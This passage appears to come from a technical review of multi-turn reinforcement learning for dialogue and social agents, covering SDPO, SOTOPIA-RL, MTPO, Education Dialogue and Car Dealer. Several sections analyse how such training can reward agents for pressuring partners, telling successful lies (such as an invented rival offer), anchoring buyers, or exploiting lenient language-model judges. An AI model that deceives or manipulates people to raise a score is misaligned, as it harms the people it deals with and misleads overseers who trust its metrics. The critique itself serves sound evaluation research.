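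Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, treat the user's next message as evidence about what the agent has just done. Their method, FACA, gives $+1$ if the simulated user confirms something, supplies requested information or ends the conversation, and $-1$ if the user asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes their mind. Vague replies count as 0. The simulator labels each of its replies with the type of reaction, and the agent never sees the label. FACA compares this score with the scores at the same point in other conversations about the same task, and adds at most half of the resulting value to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

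FACA gives credit to particular turns, but it doesn't separate luck from skill. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a user's change of mind may have nothing to do with the agent, yet FACA counts it against the preceding messages. The conversations it compares also usually have different histories. If a user confirms a proposal because the agent pressed them to, the agent gets the same $+1$ as for a good proposal. The reward for completing the task, which depends on the final state of a database, limits how much the agent can gain this way.

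Across nine customer-service tests, FACA raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. Most of the improvement came from two telecom tests in which users carry out steps on their own devices, so their next message often shows whether the agent's instructions worked. On the other seven tests, the average gain was 2.7 points for the smaller model and only 0.4 for the larger one. Assigning the positive and negative signals at random removed the smaller model's gain on telecom, so the content of the reactions mattered.

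*Iterative Policy Optimization* can average over users' replies without replaying conversations or simulating users. Its method, IterPO, deploys a model, records complete conversations with their outcomes, and trains a second network to predict the final outcome from the history and the assistant's next message. If similar messages led to scores of 8 and 4 equally often, the network learns to predict about 6. This prediction approximates $Q$, whose differences REFUEL estimates from pairs of continuations. IterPO then uses the prediction as the reward for ordinary single-reply training, deploys the improved model, and repeats.

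The network can predict well only for the kinds of messages that appear in the recorded conversations. If the deployed model nearly always answers in the same way, the data contain little evidence about other kinds of answers. The researchers suggest making the model vary its tone, length and use of emoji, but this complicates the estimate because the data no longer come from the policy they want to evaluate.

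IterPO outperformed both single-turn and multi-turn baselines over several rounds in six negotiation games between language models. But it is designed for deployment with real customers, and the paper's examples of outcomes include resolving a problem and making a purchase. Averaging over thousands of customers would avoid crediting the model's messages for sales to people who had already decided to buy. It would also accurately estimate which messages persuade the other customers, including messages that work by making a product sound better than it is.

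## Comparing stretches of a conversation: SDPO for social agents

Segment-level direct preference optimization (SDPO) compares two stretches of conversation that start from the same history and have the same number of messages. When ETO or DMPO compares whole conversations, the loss also covers greetings, goodbyes and other messages that had little effect on the result. One conversation may also score higher only because the other party behaved differently from the start. Ma and colleagues designed SDPO to reduce both problems. They tested it on agents that play characters in invented social situations, where the other party is a second character with its own aims rather than a user asking for help.

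### SOTOPIA: role-play with private goals

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built SOTOPIA, an environment for testing how language models handle social situations. Each of two players gets a character with a personality, an occupation and a secret, plus a goal that the other player can't see. In one scenario, someone is selling an antique chair for \$100. The seller's goal is to get \$90, and the buyer's is to pay \$80. Other scenarios are mostly cooperative, such as two party guests working out whether they have a friend in common. The players take up to 20 turns, and either may leave early.

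A judge, usually a language model, then gives each character seven scores. Ma and colleagues use two of them:

- The goal score, from 0 to 10, measures how far the character achieved its own goal.
- The relationship score, from −5 to 5, measures whether the conversation improved or damaged the character's relationship with the other one, as well as its reputation.

The other five cover believability, new knowledge, keeping secrets, following social rules and financial benefit. When models played the characters, GPT-4's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for goals and 0.56 for relationships, but only 0.33 for social rules and 0.22 for secrets. GPT-4 was often more lenient than people on the last two.

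Each goal score covers only one character. A buyer who gets the chair for \$80 scores well because the seller gave up \$10, but the buyer's score doesn't include that loss. Zhou and colleagues warn that models which learn to persuade or negotiate with people may also learn to manipulate them.

### How SDPO builds its pairs

The starting point is Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned to imitate conversations by GPT-4-turbo. Researchers call this behavioural cloning. The training scenarios come from Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SOTOPIA-π*, who had GPT-4 write new social tasks that don't overlap with the test. The cloned agent plays through 310 of these scenarios with a copy of itself and with GPT-4o. Any conversation in which its goal score is below 7 is a possible loser. Ma and colleagues then build a pair in three steps:

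1. **Find the faulty message.** GPT-4o picks a message by the agent that mattered for its goal and could have done more for the goal or the relationship.
2. **Try again from there.** The two players restart just before that message and produce five new conversations. The researchers keep the best one, giving priority to the goal score. If it beats the original on either score, it becomes the winner. Otherwise they discard the case.
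3. **Cut the segments.** GPT-4o marks the part of the winner that made the difference, beginning with the replaced message. The researchers take a stretch of the same length from the loser.

This produced 1,019 pairs. GPT-4o usually found the fault early, in the agent's first message 30% of the time and its second 48% of the time. The published segment lengths are all odd numbers, apparently because they count both speakers' messages and every segment begins and ends with the agent. About 89% of segments have length 3, meaning one message from the agent, the partner's reply and the agent's next message. In 845 of the pairs, the cut removed at least one exchange from the end of the winning conversation.

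Three of the paper's authors checked GPT-4o's choices on 40 random pairs. On average, they rated its choice of faulty message correct in 27.3 pairs, ambiguous in 10.7 and wrong in 2.0. For its choice of segment, the figures were 25.0, 13.3 and 1.7. "Ambiguous" mostly meant that the choice was reasonable but the checker couldn't tell whether it was the best one. Clear mistakes were rare, but the checkers were judging their own pipeline. They also didn't check whether the winning conversation deserved its higher score.

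### Does equal length cancel the partition function?

Suppose each segment contains $m$ messages by the agent, and let $\ell_j$ be the log-ratio of the $j$-th one. The SDPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\, \log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big[\ell_j^w - \ell_j^l\big]\Big).$$

This is ETO's loss restricted to the segments. With one message on each side, it is ordinary DPO.

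To justify it, Ma and colleagues start from DMPO's penalty on occupancy measures, which makes the partition function a single constant $Z$. The reward of every turn then includes the same term $\beta \log Z$. If the winner and the loser both have $m$ turns, the term appears $m$ times in each, so it cancels without DMPO's length normalization. This part of the argument is correct, given DMPO's assumptions.

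The next step is to replace the occupancy measures with probabilities that a computer can calculate. As in DMPO's derivation, the ratio for each turn contains the log-ratios of all the agent's messages up to that point. (The formula printed in *SDPO* also omits the current message, but then a one-message segment would give no training signal at all.) If $\ell_{\text{before}}$ is the total for the messages before the segment, the rewards are

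$$r_j = \beta\,\big(\ell_{\text{before}} + \ell_1 + \dots + \ell_j\big) + \beta \log Z.$$

Adding them up over the segment gives

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j = m\beta\,\ell_{\text{before}} + \beta\,\big(m\,\ell_1 + (m-1)\,\ell_2 + \dots + \ell_m\big) + m\beta \log Z.$$

The first and last terms are the same for winner and loser, so they cancel. The remaining weights are $m$, $m-1$ and so on down to 1. For the usual segment with two agent messages, the first message should get twice the weight of the second. The printed loss weights them equally, so it doesn't follow from the derivation.

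Equal weights would follow from the other reward formula, in which each turn's reward is $\beta\,\ell_j + \beta \log Z(s_j)$. But each history has its own partition function in that formula, so the $\beta \log Z(s_j)$ terms don't cancel after the first turn, even with equal lengths. The derivation in *SDPO* combines the equal weights from this formula with the constant $Z$ from the previous one.

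The correct weights are DMPO's with $\gamma$ close to 1, multiplied by $m$. In the tenant example, if a two-message segment started at the question about Friday, these weights would give the reply to that question two-thirds of the total, where SDPO gives it half. Ma and colleagues didn't test the unequal weights, so it isn't clear whether these would have worked better or worse than equal ones.

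The loss has a better justification in the analysis by Xiong and colleagues, where $V(s)$ is the value of a history. For any segment that starts at history $s_1$ and leads to history $s_{m+1}$,

$$V(s_{m+1}) = \beta \sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell_j + V(s_1) + (\text{luck in the partner's replies}).$$

The two segments share $s_1$, so its value cancels. If the label shows which segment left the agent in the better position, equal weights are correct except for the effect of luck. This argument also holds for segments of different lengths. But the actual labels compare finished conversations, so they also reflect what happened after the segments ended.

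### Two objections to DMPO

Ma and colleagues argue that DMPO counts the discount factor $\gamma$ twice, because the occupancy measure already includes $\gamma^t$ and DMPO multiplies each reward by $\gamma^t$ again when it compares conversations. This objection seems mistaken. In the ratio of two occupancy measures, $\gamma^t$ cancels, so the reward formula contains no discount. DMPO then discounts the rewards once, which matches an objective that gives later turns less weight. Judges may not care less about the end of a conversation, but that is a separate objection.

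They also object that Shi and colleagues divide each side's total by a factor that depends on its length without justifying it. The criticism is fair, because the division also changes the assumption about what judges compare. Segments of equal length avoid this problem because both sides would have the same factor. But SDPO still inherits a more basic difficulty from DMPO, which is that the best occupancy measure may not belong to any real policy.

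Like *DiaTool-DPO*, *SDPO* gives DMPO's weights without the factor $\gamma^t$. If *SDPO*'s experiments used this version, the DMPO baseline emphasized early messages less than the original method does.

### Results

Ma and colleagues tested every agent with three partners: a copy of itself, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o was the judge. Each cell gives the goal score followed by the relationship score, and the last column averages all six numbers:

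| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Copy of itself | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 7.24 / 1.94 | 7.70 / 2.49 | 7.19 / 2.13 | 4.78 |
| Cloning | 7.81 / 3.05 | 7.53 / 2.78 | 7.18 / 2.59 | 5.16 |
| Cloning, then fine-tuning on SDPO's winners | 7.76 / 3.05 | 7.65 / 2.88 | 7.18 / 2.52 | 5.17 |
| Cloning, then DPO | 7.95 / 3.28 | 7.80 / 2.97 | 7.32 / 2.70 | 5.34 |
| Cloning, then ETO | 8.29 / 3.39 | 8.02 / 3.03 | 7.38 / 2.56 | 5.45 |
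| Cloning, then DMPO | 8.28 / 3.37 | 8.00 / 2.98 | 7.41 / 2.54 | 5.43 |
| Cloning, then SDPO | 8.56 / 3.69 | 8.13 / 3.16 | 7.53 / 2.71 | 5.63 |

SDPO had the highest score in every column. It beat GPT-4-turbo, which wrote the conversations for cloning and averaged 5.32. Imitating the winning conversations added almost nothing, so most of the benefit came from contrasting them with the losing ones. SDPO also came first with another base model, Mistral 7B.

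SDPO's lead over ETO and DMPO is clearest when the agent talks to itself. With GPT-4o as the partner, its goal score is only 0.11 higher than ETO's, and each figure comes from a single test. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results for other methods on the same benchmark with three random seeds. The methods' goal scores on the full set had standard deviations of 0.01 to 0.10.

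On SOTOPIA's hardest tasks, SDPO averaged 4.44, ahead of DPO at 4.23, ETO at 4.20, DMPO at 4.11 and behavioral cloning at 3.86. ETO and DMPO, which compare whole conversations, did no better than DPO, which compares single replies.

A second experiment varied the lengths of the segments. The table shows goal scores, with lengths that count both speakers' messages:

| Losing segment | Winning segment | Copy of itself | GPT-4o |
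|---|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.40 | 8.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 8.34 | 8.09 |
| Length chosen by GPT-4o | Same length | 8.56 | 8.13 |
| 1 | 3 | 7.77 | 7.68 |
| 3 | 5 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| 3 | 1 | collapsed | collapsed |
| 5 | 3 | collapsed | collapsed |
| To the end | To the end | 8.19 | 7.97 |

Going from one agent message to two made the largest difference. Letting GPT-4o choose the length seems to have helped a little more, but 89% of its choices were 3, so the final 0.16-point gain in self-chat may be partly due to chance.

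Two of the runs with unequal lengths collapsed, leaving models that couldn't hold a normal conversation. Ma and colleagues see the poor results for unequal segments as support for their theory, because the partition function no longer cancels. They add that the damage shrinks as the lengths become more similar. But the segments differ by one agent message both in pairs with lengths 1 and 3 and in pairs with lengths 3 and 5, so the same amount, $\beta \log Z$, is left over in each. The theory doesn't explain why the pairs with lengths 3 and 5 did so much better.

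In both collapsed runs, the losing segment was the longer one. Training can reduce the loss by making losing messages less likely, and a longer losing segment contains more of them. This would fit Shi and colleagues' finding that plain DPO gets worse as the losing trajectories get longer. Equal lengths may therefore help by keeping the two sides balanced, whether or not they cancel a partition function.

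The last row helps separate the effects of SDPO's two changes. These pairs start at the faulty message, like SDPO's, but run to the end of each conversation. They did slightly worse than ETO's pairs, which come from entirely new conversations and scored 8.29 and 8.02, so a shared starting point had no visible benefit on its own. The comparison is imperfect because ETO's new conversations also had better winners, but SDPO's improvement seems to come mainly from cutting the segments short.

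### When the partner gives way

Ma and colleagues restart at the faulty message partly to limit how much the partner's replies can vary. Chance still affects the scores, and choosing the best of five attempts adds to its effect. Suppose the agent's messages are all equally good, and the partner's response is equally likely to lead to a score of 8 or 4. A conversation that scores 4 can become the losing side of a pair. The chance that at least one of the five new attempts scores 8 is $1 - (1/2)^5$, or about 97%. The pipeline would nearly always produce a pair, and GPT-4o would then have to identify a faulty message and a decisive segment even though the agent did no better in the winning conversation. Training on both of the agent's messages in the segment can also credit the second message for the partner's friendly reply before it.

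Treating the partner's behaviour as noise makes sense when it has nothing to do with the agent, but in a negotiation the agent is trying to change that behaviour. If the buyer's new message persuades the seller to accept \$80, the goal score rises because the seller gave way, and the new message becomes the winner. The instructions to GPT-4o cover the agent's goal and, as long as it doesn't hinder the goal, warming up the relationship, but not whether the partner got what it needed. A shared history removes only the differences that existed before the message, so the label still reflects the message's influence on the partner.

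The choice of partner may strengthen this incentive. Zhou and colleagues observed that GPT-4 tended to propose compromises, whereas people held out for what they wanted. For an agent that practises on such partners, pressing its demands may work more often than it would with people.

The results with two copies of the same agent are the best evidence that SDPO doesn't merely teach one side to gain at the other's expense. The score appears to average over both characters, and it rose from 7.81 to 8.56, so the two sides together achieved more of their goals. This is possible because many of the tasks are cooperative. In a sale where one side's gain is the other's loss, we can't tell from the average which side gave way.

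### What rising relationship scores leave open

Relationship scores mostly rose along with goal scores. Ma and colleagues infer that training made the agents more socially intelligent rather than teaching them to reach their goals through "threatening and deception".

This is reasonable evidence about threats, because an agent that openly threatened its partners would probably damage the relationship, and the judge would see it in the transcript. But the relationship score didn't always rise. With GPT-4o-mini as the partner, ETO and DMPO raised the cloned agent's goal score but slightly lowered its relationship score. SDPO did the same on the hardest tasks with that partner, raising the goal score from 4.43 to 5.20 and lowering the relationship score from 1.76 to 1.64.

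The scores are much weaker evidence about deception. Suppose the buyer invents another seller offering a similar chair for \$75. The chair's owner believes it, agrees to \$80 and parts from the buyer on good terms. The buyer's goal score is high and the relationship is intact, because a successful lie doesn't upset the person who believes it. The pipeline also uses relationship scores to select winners, so their rise is partly a direct result of training and not an independent check on it.

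SOTOPIA's score for social rules would come closer to answering the question, but the published results cover only goals and relationships. GPT-4 also rates social rules leniently, which would limit what that score could show. Answering the question would require comparing the agent's claims with the facts in its character description and counting the false ones.

Another reason for doubt is that GPT-4o finds the faults, chooses the segments and scores the final test in SDPO, with no human ratings of the trained agents for comparison. Wang and colleagues trained agents on conversations that GPT-4 had rated highly, then asked people to rate the results. On hard tasks, GPT-4 gave the best trained agent a goal score of 5.71, close to the 5.89 it gave GPT-4 itself. People gave the two agents 4.29 and 5.25. The gap between GPT-4's scores and the human ratings grew as training continued to optimize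 GPT-4's scores.

### SOTOPIA-RL: scoring each message in hindsight

*Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi et al., 2025) assigns credit to single messages instead of segments. GPT-4o reads a finished conversation and rates each message's contribution between 0 and 1. The message's reward is this rating multiplied by the conversation's overall score. The researchers calculate rewards separately for the goal, relationship and knowledge scores, put the three on a common scale and average them. They then train a reward model to predict this average from the earlier conversation alone, and use that model to train Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, one reply at a time.

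The loss therefore covers one reply, while the label horizon is the whole conversation. This longer horizon improved results on the hard tasks. With a cloned agent as the partner, the full method reached a goal score of 7.81, compared with 6.69 when GPT-4o rated each message without seeing what followed. Cloning alone scored 6.76.

The improvement was smaller in human ratings than in GPT-4o's. Human raters gave the final agent 5.89 and a version trained only on the goal score 5.80, a difference of 0.09. GPT-4o ranked the two agents in the same order but gave them 7.81 and 7.21, a difference of 0.60.

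Training also made the agent worse at keeping its own secrets. On the full set of tasks, its secret-keeping score fell from −0.09 after cloning to −0.61, on a scale from −10 to 0. Giving the goal reward twice the weight of the other two lowered the score to −1.31. None of the three rewards had this effect by itself. Zhou and colleagues point out that revealing a secret can build trust, so disclosure may help an agent that must both please its partner and win.

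Yu and colleagues explain that the quality of a message is only loosely related to success because a misleading claim can help an agent get a better result in a negotiation. Their reward can therefore favor misleading claims that succeed, since GPT-4o rates a message by its contribution to the result. To rule out reward hacking, they varied the partner and the judge, and the agent kept its lead over the cloned one with all five of each. Their safety tests measured toxic language and answers to moral questions, which would not reveal whether the agent wins by misleading its partner.

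### Newer methods on the same benchmark

Liu and colleagues, five of whom also worked on SDPO, went back to comparing whole conversations. Their method, iStar, applies a trajectory-level DPO loss to a separate model instead of the agent. The log-ratio between that model and the agent's previous version is the reward for each message. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent on this reward combined with the score for the entire conversation. The separate model can identify useful messages without anyone labelling them, but it learns from pairs in which the outcome still depends on chance differences in the partner's behaviour as well as the agent's skill.

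These goal scores come from tests with GPT-4o as both partner and judge:

| Method | Base model | All tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SDPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.13 | 6.69 |
| SOTOPIA-RL | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.31 | 7.17 |
| GRPO, Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.14 | 6.68 |
| iStar with GRPO | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.45 | 7.16 |
| iStar with GRPO | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.36 | 6.76 |

iStar's largest gains on SOTOPIA are 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%, although the paper reports them as 14% and 48%. The agents in the last three rows also write out their reasoning before each message, so the table can't show which training method is best. Reasoning seems to help on this benchmark. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) trains an agent to adjust how much it reasons. Yu and colleagues report that the agent scored 7.50 on the hard tasks while using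 more than 640 tokens per message.

Other researchers have changed how the agent practises or receives credit. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) trains a single model on conversations in which it plays both characters. *SAVOIR* (2026) divides credit among messages using Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each contributor with the average value it adds to different combinations of the others.

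Scores from different papers are hard to compare because they depend heavily on the partner and the judge. In *SocialRL* (2026), with GPT-5.5 as the partner, an agent trained with SOTOPIA-RL had a goal score of 6.49, below the 6.87 of a cloned agent. The paper's own method reached 7.16 with the same base model. *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents* (2026) reports a score for SOTOPIA-RL of only 4.791 on all tasks and 3.000 on the hard ones. The evidence for SDPO is also narrow, since Ma and colleagues tested it only on SOTOPIA.

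### Checking the agreement instead of the conversation

In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a high goal score means the two sides reached a workable agreement. Three of the researchers had worked on SDPO. Their benchmark, HICO-Bench, contains 180 everyday problems, such as splitting a \$240 bill for a fence or finding a time to meet. Each side has private limits on what it can accept. After the conversation, both sides separately record what they agreed. A program checks that the records match and respect both sides' limits, and a language model checks that the conversation supports the records. For example, an agent fails if it approves a request by claiming authority it doesn't have.

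Across thirteen models, 36% of conversations with a goal score of at least 8 failed one or both checks. GPT-5.6 Luna had a slightly higher average goal score than Gemini 3.7 Flash (9.61 against 9.54) but passed both checks in 52% of cases, compared with 82.5% for Gemini.

One example shows how an agreeable partner can hide an error. Two characters want to use the same table at different times. The untrained agent wrongly says their times overlap, and its partner accepts this. Both later record a plan that works, so checking only the records would miss the false statement.

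Kang and colleagues also trained on these checks. Every problem has two versions that differ in one private fact, and no plan works in both. For example, a colleague either can give her presentation and only needs help with a slide, or can't attend and needs a replacement. After each turn, the researchers ask the agent what plan it would record, without adding the question to the conversation. A turn earns credit when it leads the agent to the right plan in each version, such as by asking whether the colleague can attend. This training raised the share of conversations in which Qwen3 8B passed both checks from 20.4% to 28.3%, compared with 26.3% for GRPO.

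The check on the plan gives the agent less reason to push its partner into agreement. In the chair sale, the buyer's goal score rises when the seller concedes. With the plan, the private limits stay fixed, so if a partner agrees to pay more than she can afford, the plan fails for both sides. Someone has to write down those limits in advance. Even then, the method doesn't distinguish a fair division of the bill from an unfair one that both sides can barely afford.

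## Judging replies against judging conversations: the Education Dialogue experiment

Yu and colleagues got better social agents when GPT-4o rated each message after reading the whole conversation. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, had already compared judging replies with judging conversations more directly. They trained one version of a teacher model on judgments of single replies and another on judgments of finished conversations, then asked a judge which version taught better. They expected conversation-level judgments to work better because a reply such as a request for more details can look unhelpful until the user responds.

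### A student with a hidden learning style

The researchers built an environment called Education Dialogue. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote conversations in which a teacher explains a topic, such as photosynthesis or the French Revolution, to a student who prefers one of four learning methods: discussion, lectures, hands-on activities, or stories and games. The teacher doesn't know which, and a student who dislikes the teacher's method may become rude, anxious or disengaged. Some teachers adapt, while others insist on their own method or blame the student. Google Research's *Education Dialogue Dataset* contains 40,000 of these conversations for training and 7,234 for testing.

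Shani and colleagues fine-tuned one small language model to play the teacher and another to play the student, then trained only the teacher further. They ran the experiment with models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters.

Gemini Ultra labeled each pair of conversations by reading both and picking the better one. Its instructions describe a teacher who presents information clearly and enthusiastically and encourages questions, and a student who feels comfortable asking for clarification, offering ideas and disagreeing. It was also told to consider elements "other than whether the student was able to understand the topic".

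### Three ways to label a pair

The experiment used three kinds of label:

- Forecast labels compare two replies to the same history. The judge predicts which one will lead to a better interaction.
- Played-out labels also compare two replies to the same history, but the teacher and student first continue the conversation to its end from each. The judge then compares the finished conversations, much as REFUEL does with scores.
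- Whole-conversation labels compare two conversations on the same topic that ran separately from the beginning.

Forecast and played-out labels both train the model on one reply at a time, so comparing them isolates the effect of a longer label horizon. Whole-conversation labels change more than the horizon, because the training method must also assign credit among the teacher's messages.

### How MTPO works

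The paper's main method, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), learns from whole-conversation labels. It uses a preference model, which takes two finished conversations and predicts how likely the judge is to prefer the first. Unlike DPO, MTPO doesn't assume that every conversation has a hidden score.

This matters when preferences are circular. Suppose a judge prefers discussions to lectures, lectures to games, and games to discussions, each two-thirds of the time. The Bradley–Terry model can only give all three the same score, which suggests that any choice is equally good. But a teacher who always holds discussions will lose two-thirds of comparisons with one who always plays games. A teacher who chooses each format a third of the time will win half of all comparisons against any opponent. This policy is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no other policy is preferred to it.

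MTPO looks for such a policy by repeating four steps:

1. The current teacher has two conversations with the student model on the same topic.
2. The preference model estimates each conversation's chance of winning. This is self-play, because the teacher competes against itself.
3. A second network, the value model, learns to predict from an unfinished conversation how likely it is to win.
4. Training makes a message more likely if the conversation turned out better than the value model predicted, and less likely if it turned out worse. A KL penalty keeps the teacher close to the reference policy.

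The teacher's opponent improves along with it, so a message that helped it win in an early round may not help later.

Let $Q_t(s,a)$ be the chance that a conversation will beat one of the current teacher's conversations if the teacher sends message $a$ after history $s$, minus the expected KL penalties. The opposing conversation starts from the beginning, not from $s$. The comparison therefore includes conversations that took a different path and never reached $s$. In the theoretical version of MTPO, the next policy is

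$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\; \pi_t(a \mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\; e^{\eta\, Q_t(s,a)},$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\alpha$ sets the price of drifting, like $\beta$ in DPO. Suppose two messages are equally likely under both the current and the reference policy, with $Q_t$ values of 0.6 and 0.4. With $\eta = 1$, the next policy gives them probabilities of about 55% and 45%.

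At the equilibrium, the policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$. This has the same form as the solution DPO starts from, with $Q$ in place of the reward. But $Q$ depends on the policy itself, so MTPO has to approach the equilibrium step by step.

Shani and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the equilibrium, with the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy at most a constant divided by the number of iterations. The guarantee holds when the KL penalties are included and $Q$ is known exactly for every history. The version they used with language models estimates $Q$ and omits the term that keeps each new policy close to the previous one.

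MTPO is much more complex to train than DPO. It trains online, so it needs a simulated user to generate new conversations, as well as a preference model and a value model. But $Q$ averages over the replies a user might give, so unpredictable replies don't bias it as they do the whole-conversation DPO loss. The experiments don't include DPO, so they don't measure how much this helps in practice.

### Which teacher the judge preferred

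For the final comparison, Gemini Ultra judged 1,000 conversations for each pair of teachers. MTPO-τ is a variant of MTPO whose practice conversations come from a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. The table shows how often the judge preferred the first teacher to the second:

| Comparison | 770M model | 3B model |
|---|---:|---:|
| RLHF on forecast labels, over fine-tuning only | 0.794 | 0.705 |
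| RLHF on whole conversations, over RLHF on forecast labels | 0.548 | 0.820 |
| MTPO-τ, over RLHF on forecast labels | 0.723 | 0.951 |
| MTPO-τ, over RLHF on whole conversations | 0.712 | 0.861 |

The second row is the fairest test of conversation-level feedback, since both teachers learned through RLHF. Conversation-level feedback had a small advantage for the 770M model and a large one for the 3B model. MTPO-τ has a bigger lead over reply-level RLHF because it also replaces the fixed reward model with self-play. For the smaller model, that change seems to account for most of the lead.

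A broader comparison, which included the played-out labels, used a cheaper judge, Flan-T5 XL, and three training runs for each method. Played-out labels did no better than forecasts. RLHF on played-out labels won 48.5% of comparisons against RLHF on forecast labels, and the figure was 49% with Nash-MD, a single-turn method that also seeks a Nash equilibrium. RLHF on whole conversations won about 59–60% of comparisons against RLHF on either kind of reply-level label.

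So a longer label horizon didn't help by itself. Shani and colleagues suggest several reasons why reply-level labels did worse than whole-conversation labels:

- One reply's effect on a whole conversation is hard to predict, so models trained on reply-level labels are inaccurate.
- A played-out label shows how well the old teacher continued from a reply. As training changes the teacher, the label becomes out of date.
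- Reply-level labels compare only replies to the same history. They can't show that a different approach from the start would have been better.

REFUEL generates new continuations at every iteration to keep its labels from becoming outdated, which may be why playing conversations out worked better for REFUEL. Randomness in the student's replies may also have made the played-out labels less reliable, because it can affect the ending more than the reply being compared does.

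The inaccurate labels seem to have hurt Nash-MD most. With forecast labels, it beat the fine-tuned teacher only 65.3% of the time, compared with 83.6% for RLHF. The researchers attribute this to Nash-MD following its inaccurate preference model further, while RLHF stayed closer to the reference policy. They also think MTPO-τ beat plain MTPO, 56.1% to 43.9%, because the mixture keeps the practice conversations varied. If a teacher nearly always says the same things, its two conversations are too similar to compare usefully.

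### A good lesson according to a language model

Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations, labelled the training pairs and judged the final teachers. Shani and colleagues say that their goal in this environment was to match Gemini Ultra's preferences, not those of human raters. The results therefore show that training on whole conversations matched Gemini Ultra's preferences better, but not that anyone would learn more.

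In one of the paper's sample conversations, a teacher lists the Central Powers in the First World War as "Germany, Austria-Hungary, and Ottoman Russia". Neither the teacher nor the student corrects the error, and the student ends by saying they understand and thanking the teacher. The judge's instructions don't mention accuracy.

They do mention the student's behaviour, so a teacher can score well by making the student more confident and talkative. In another sample, a student calls the solar system boring and asks for something more hands-on. The teacher suggests building a scale model, and the student soon asks to add the moons. Whole-conversation labels can credit the teacher's suggestion for that change, which seems desirable here. They would also credit a teacher who made the student enthusiastic by dropping the difficult parts of the lesson.

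Research on tutoring has continued to reward whole conversations, but learning remains difficult to measure. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models, of which 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching but only 34 measured a later outcome for the learner or the task. They write that rewards for single replies are easier for a model to learn from but also easier to exploit, while delayed outcomes reflect learning more closely but are noisy and depend on the simulated student.

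*The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) rewards a tutor for the whole conversation because withholding an answer early can help later. It criticises simulated students that only act confused, as they make artificial mistakes and learn unnaturally well. Its student is a language model that actually gets the problems wrong. The student in Education Dialogue plays a role, so it may be easier to win over than a real child.

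### Car Dealer: when the score is the sale price

Shani and colleagues ran a second experiment in which a model sells cars. The task, Car Dealer, comes from *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), a set of test environments for multi-turn reinforcement learning. A simulated buyer wants a particular kind of car within a budget, and the seller wants a high price. There are three types of buyer and three types of seller, each with its own strategy. For example, a seller who likes to give discounts should do well with a buyer who likes to receive them.

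Here there is an explicit reward, because a language model can read the final price from the transcript. The researchers also converted the prices into preferences. Given two conversations, the one with the higher price was more likely to win, according to the Bradley–Terry formula. They could then check whether a dealer trained only on comparisons would do as well as one trained on the prices themselves. The results are averages over five runs, and the paper gives no unit:

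| What the dealer learned from | Average price |
|---|---:|
| The price itself, with ordinary reinforcement learning | 58.4 |
| Comparisons calculated from the price, with MTPO | 57.1 |
| A reward model trained on comparisons, with RLHF | 53.2 |
| A preference model trained on comparisons, with MTPO | 58.6 |

The last dealer matched the one trained on prices, although it learned from less information. It also did better than RLHF, even though the comparisons followed the formula that RLHF assumes. Shani and colleagues suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model to conversations unlike those it was trained on. They don't explain why MTPO did slightly worse, at 57.1, when it used exact comparisons.

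Car Dealer also illustrates the paper's argument for judging whole conversations. The researchers write that asking too high a price may seem like a mistake but can be part of a strategy that raises the final price. Suppose one dealer opens at \$24,000 and sells for \$23,000, while another opens at \$30,000 and lets the buyer bargain down to \$26,000. A judge who sees only the opening offers will probably prefer the first dealer, but the second is preferred if the label depends on the final price.

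The high opening offer works by changing what the buyer believes the car is worth. She may even leave happier than the first dealer's customer because she won a \$4,000 discount. MTPO learns to make that offer the same way it learns to ask a student how they like to learn. In both cases, an early message changes the other person's state, and the long label horizon allows a later judgment to reward that change.

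Average prices can't show how the trained dealers got their results. The dealers may have raised buyers' expectations, or learned which approach suits which buyer. Either way, the reward doesn't depend on whether the buyer got a suitable car at a fair price. Abdulhai and colleagues warn that this kind of research could be used for large-scale persuasion and manipulation.

A later paper, *Learning to Sell* (2026), provides a clearer example of steering. It trains a seller by reinforcement learning in a market with several products and buyers. In one sample negotiation, the seller rejects offers below cost and anchors the buyer towards products with higher profit margins. The paper presents this as evidence of the seller's skill.

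In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a buyer and a seller negotiate contracts with 7 to 10 terms rather than just a price, and some terms matter more to one side than to the other. The seller can therefore do better by conceding terms that matter more to the buyer. But the buyer is a frozen language model with no reward, so training improves only the seller's bargaining.

### Teachers that don't find out what the student wants

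*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025), by Wan, Wu, Shani and colleagues, tested whether a teacher trained on whole-conversation rewards adapts to its student. The researchers reused the student model and the conversation-level reward model from Education Dialogue, and limited the students to two types, those who prefer stories and those who prefer hands-on activities. A separate classifier predicted the student's type from each conversation.

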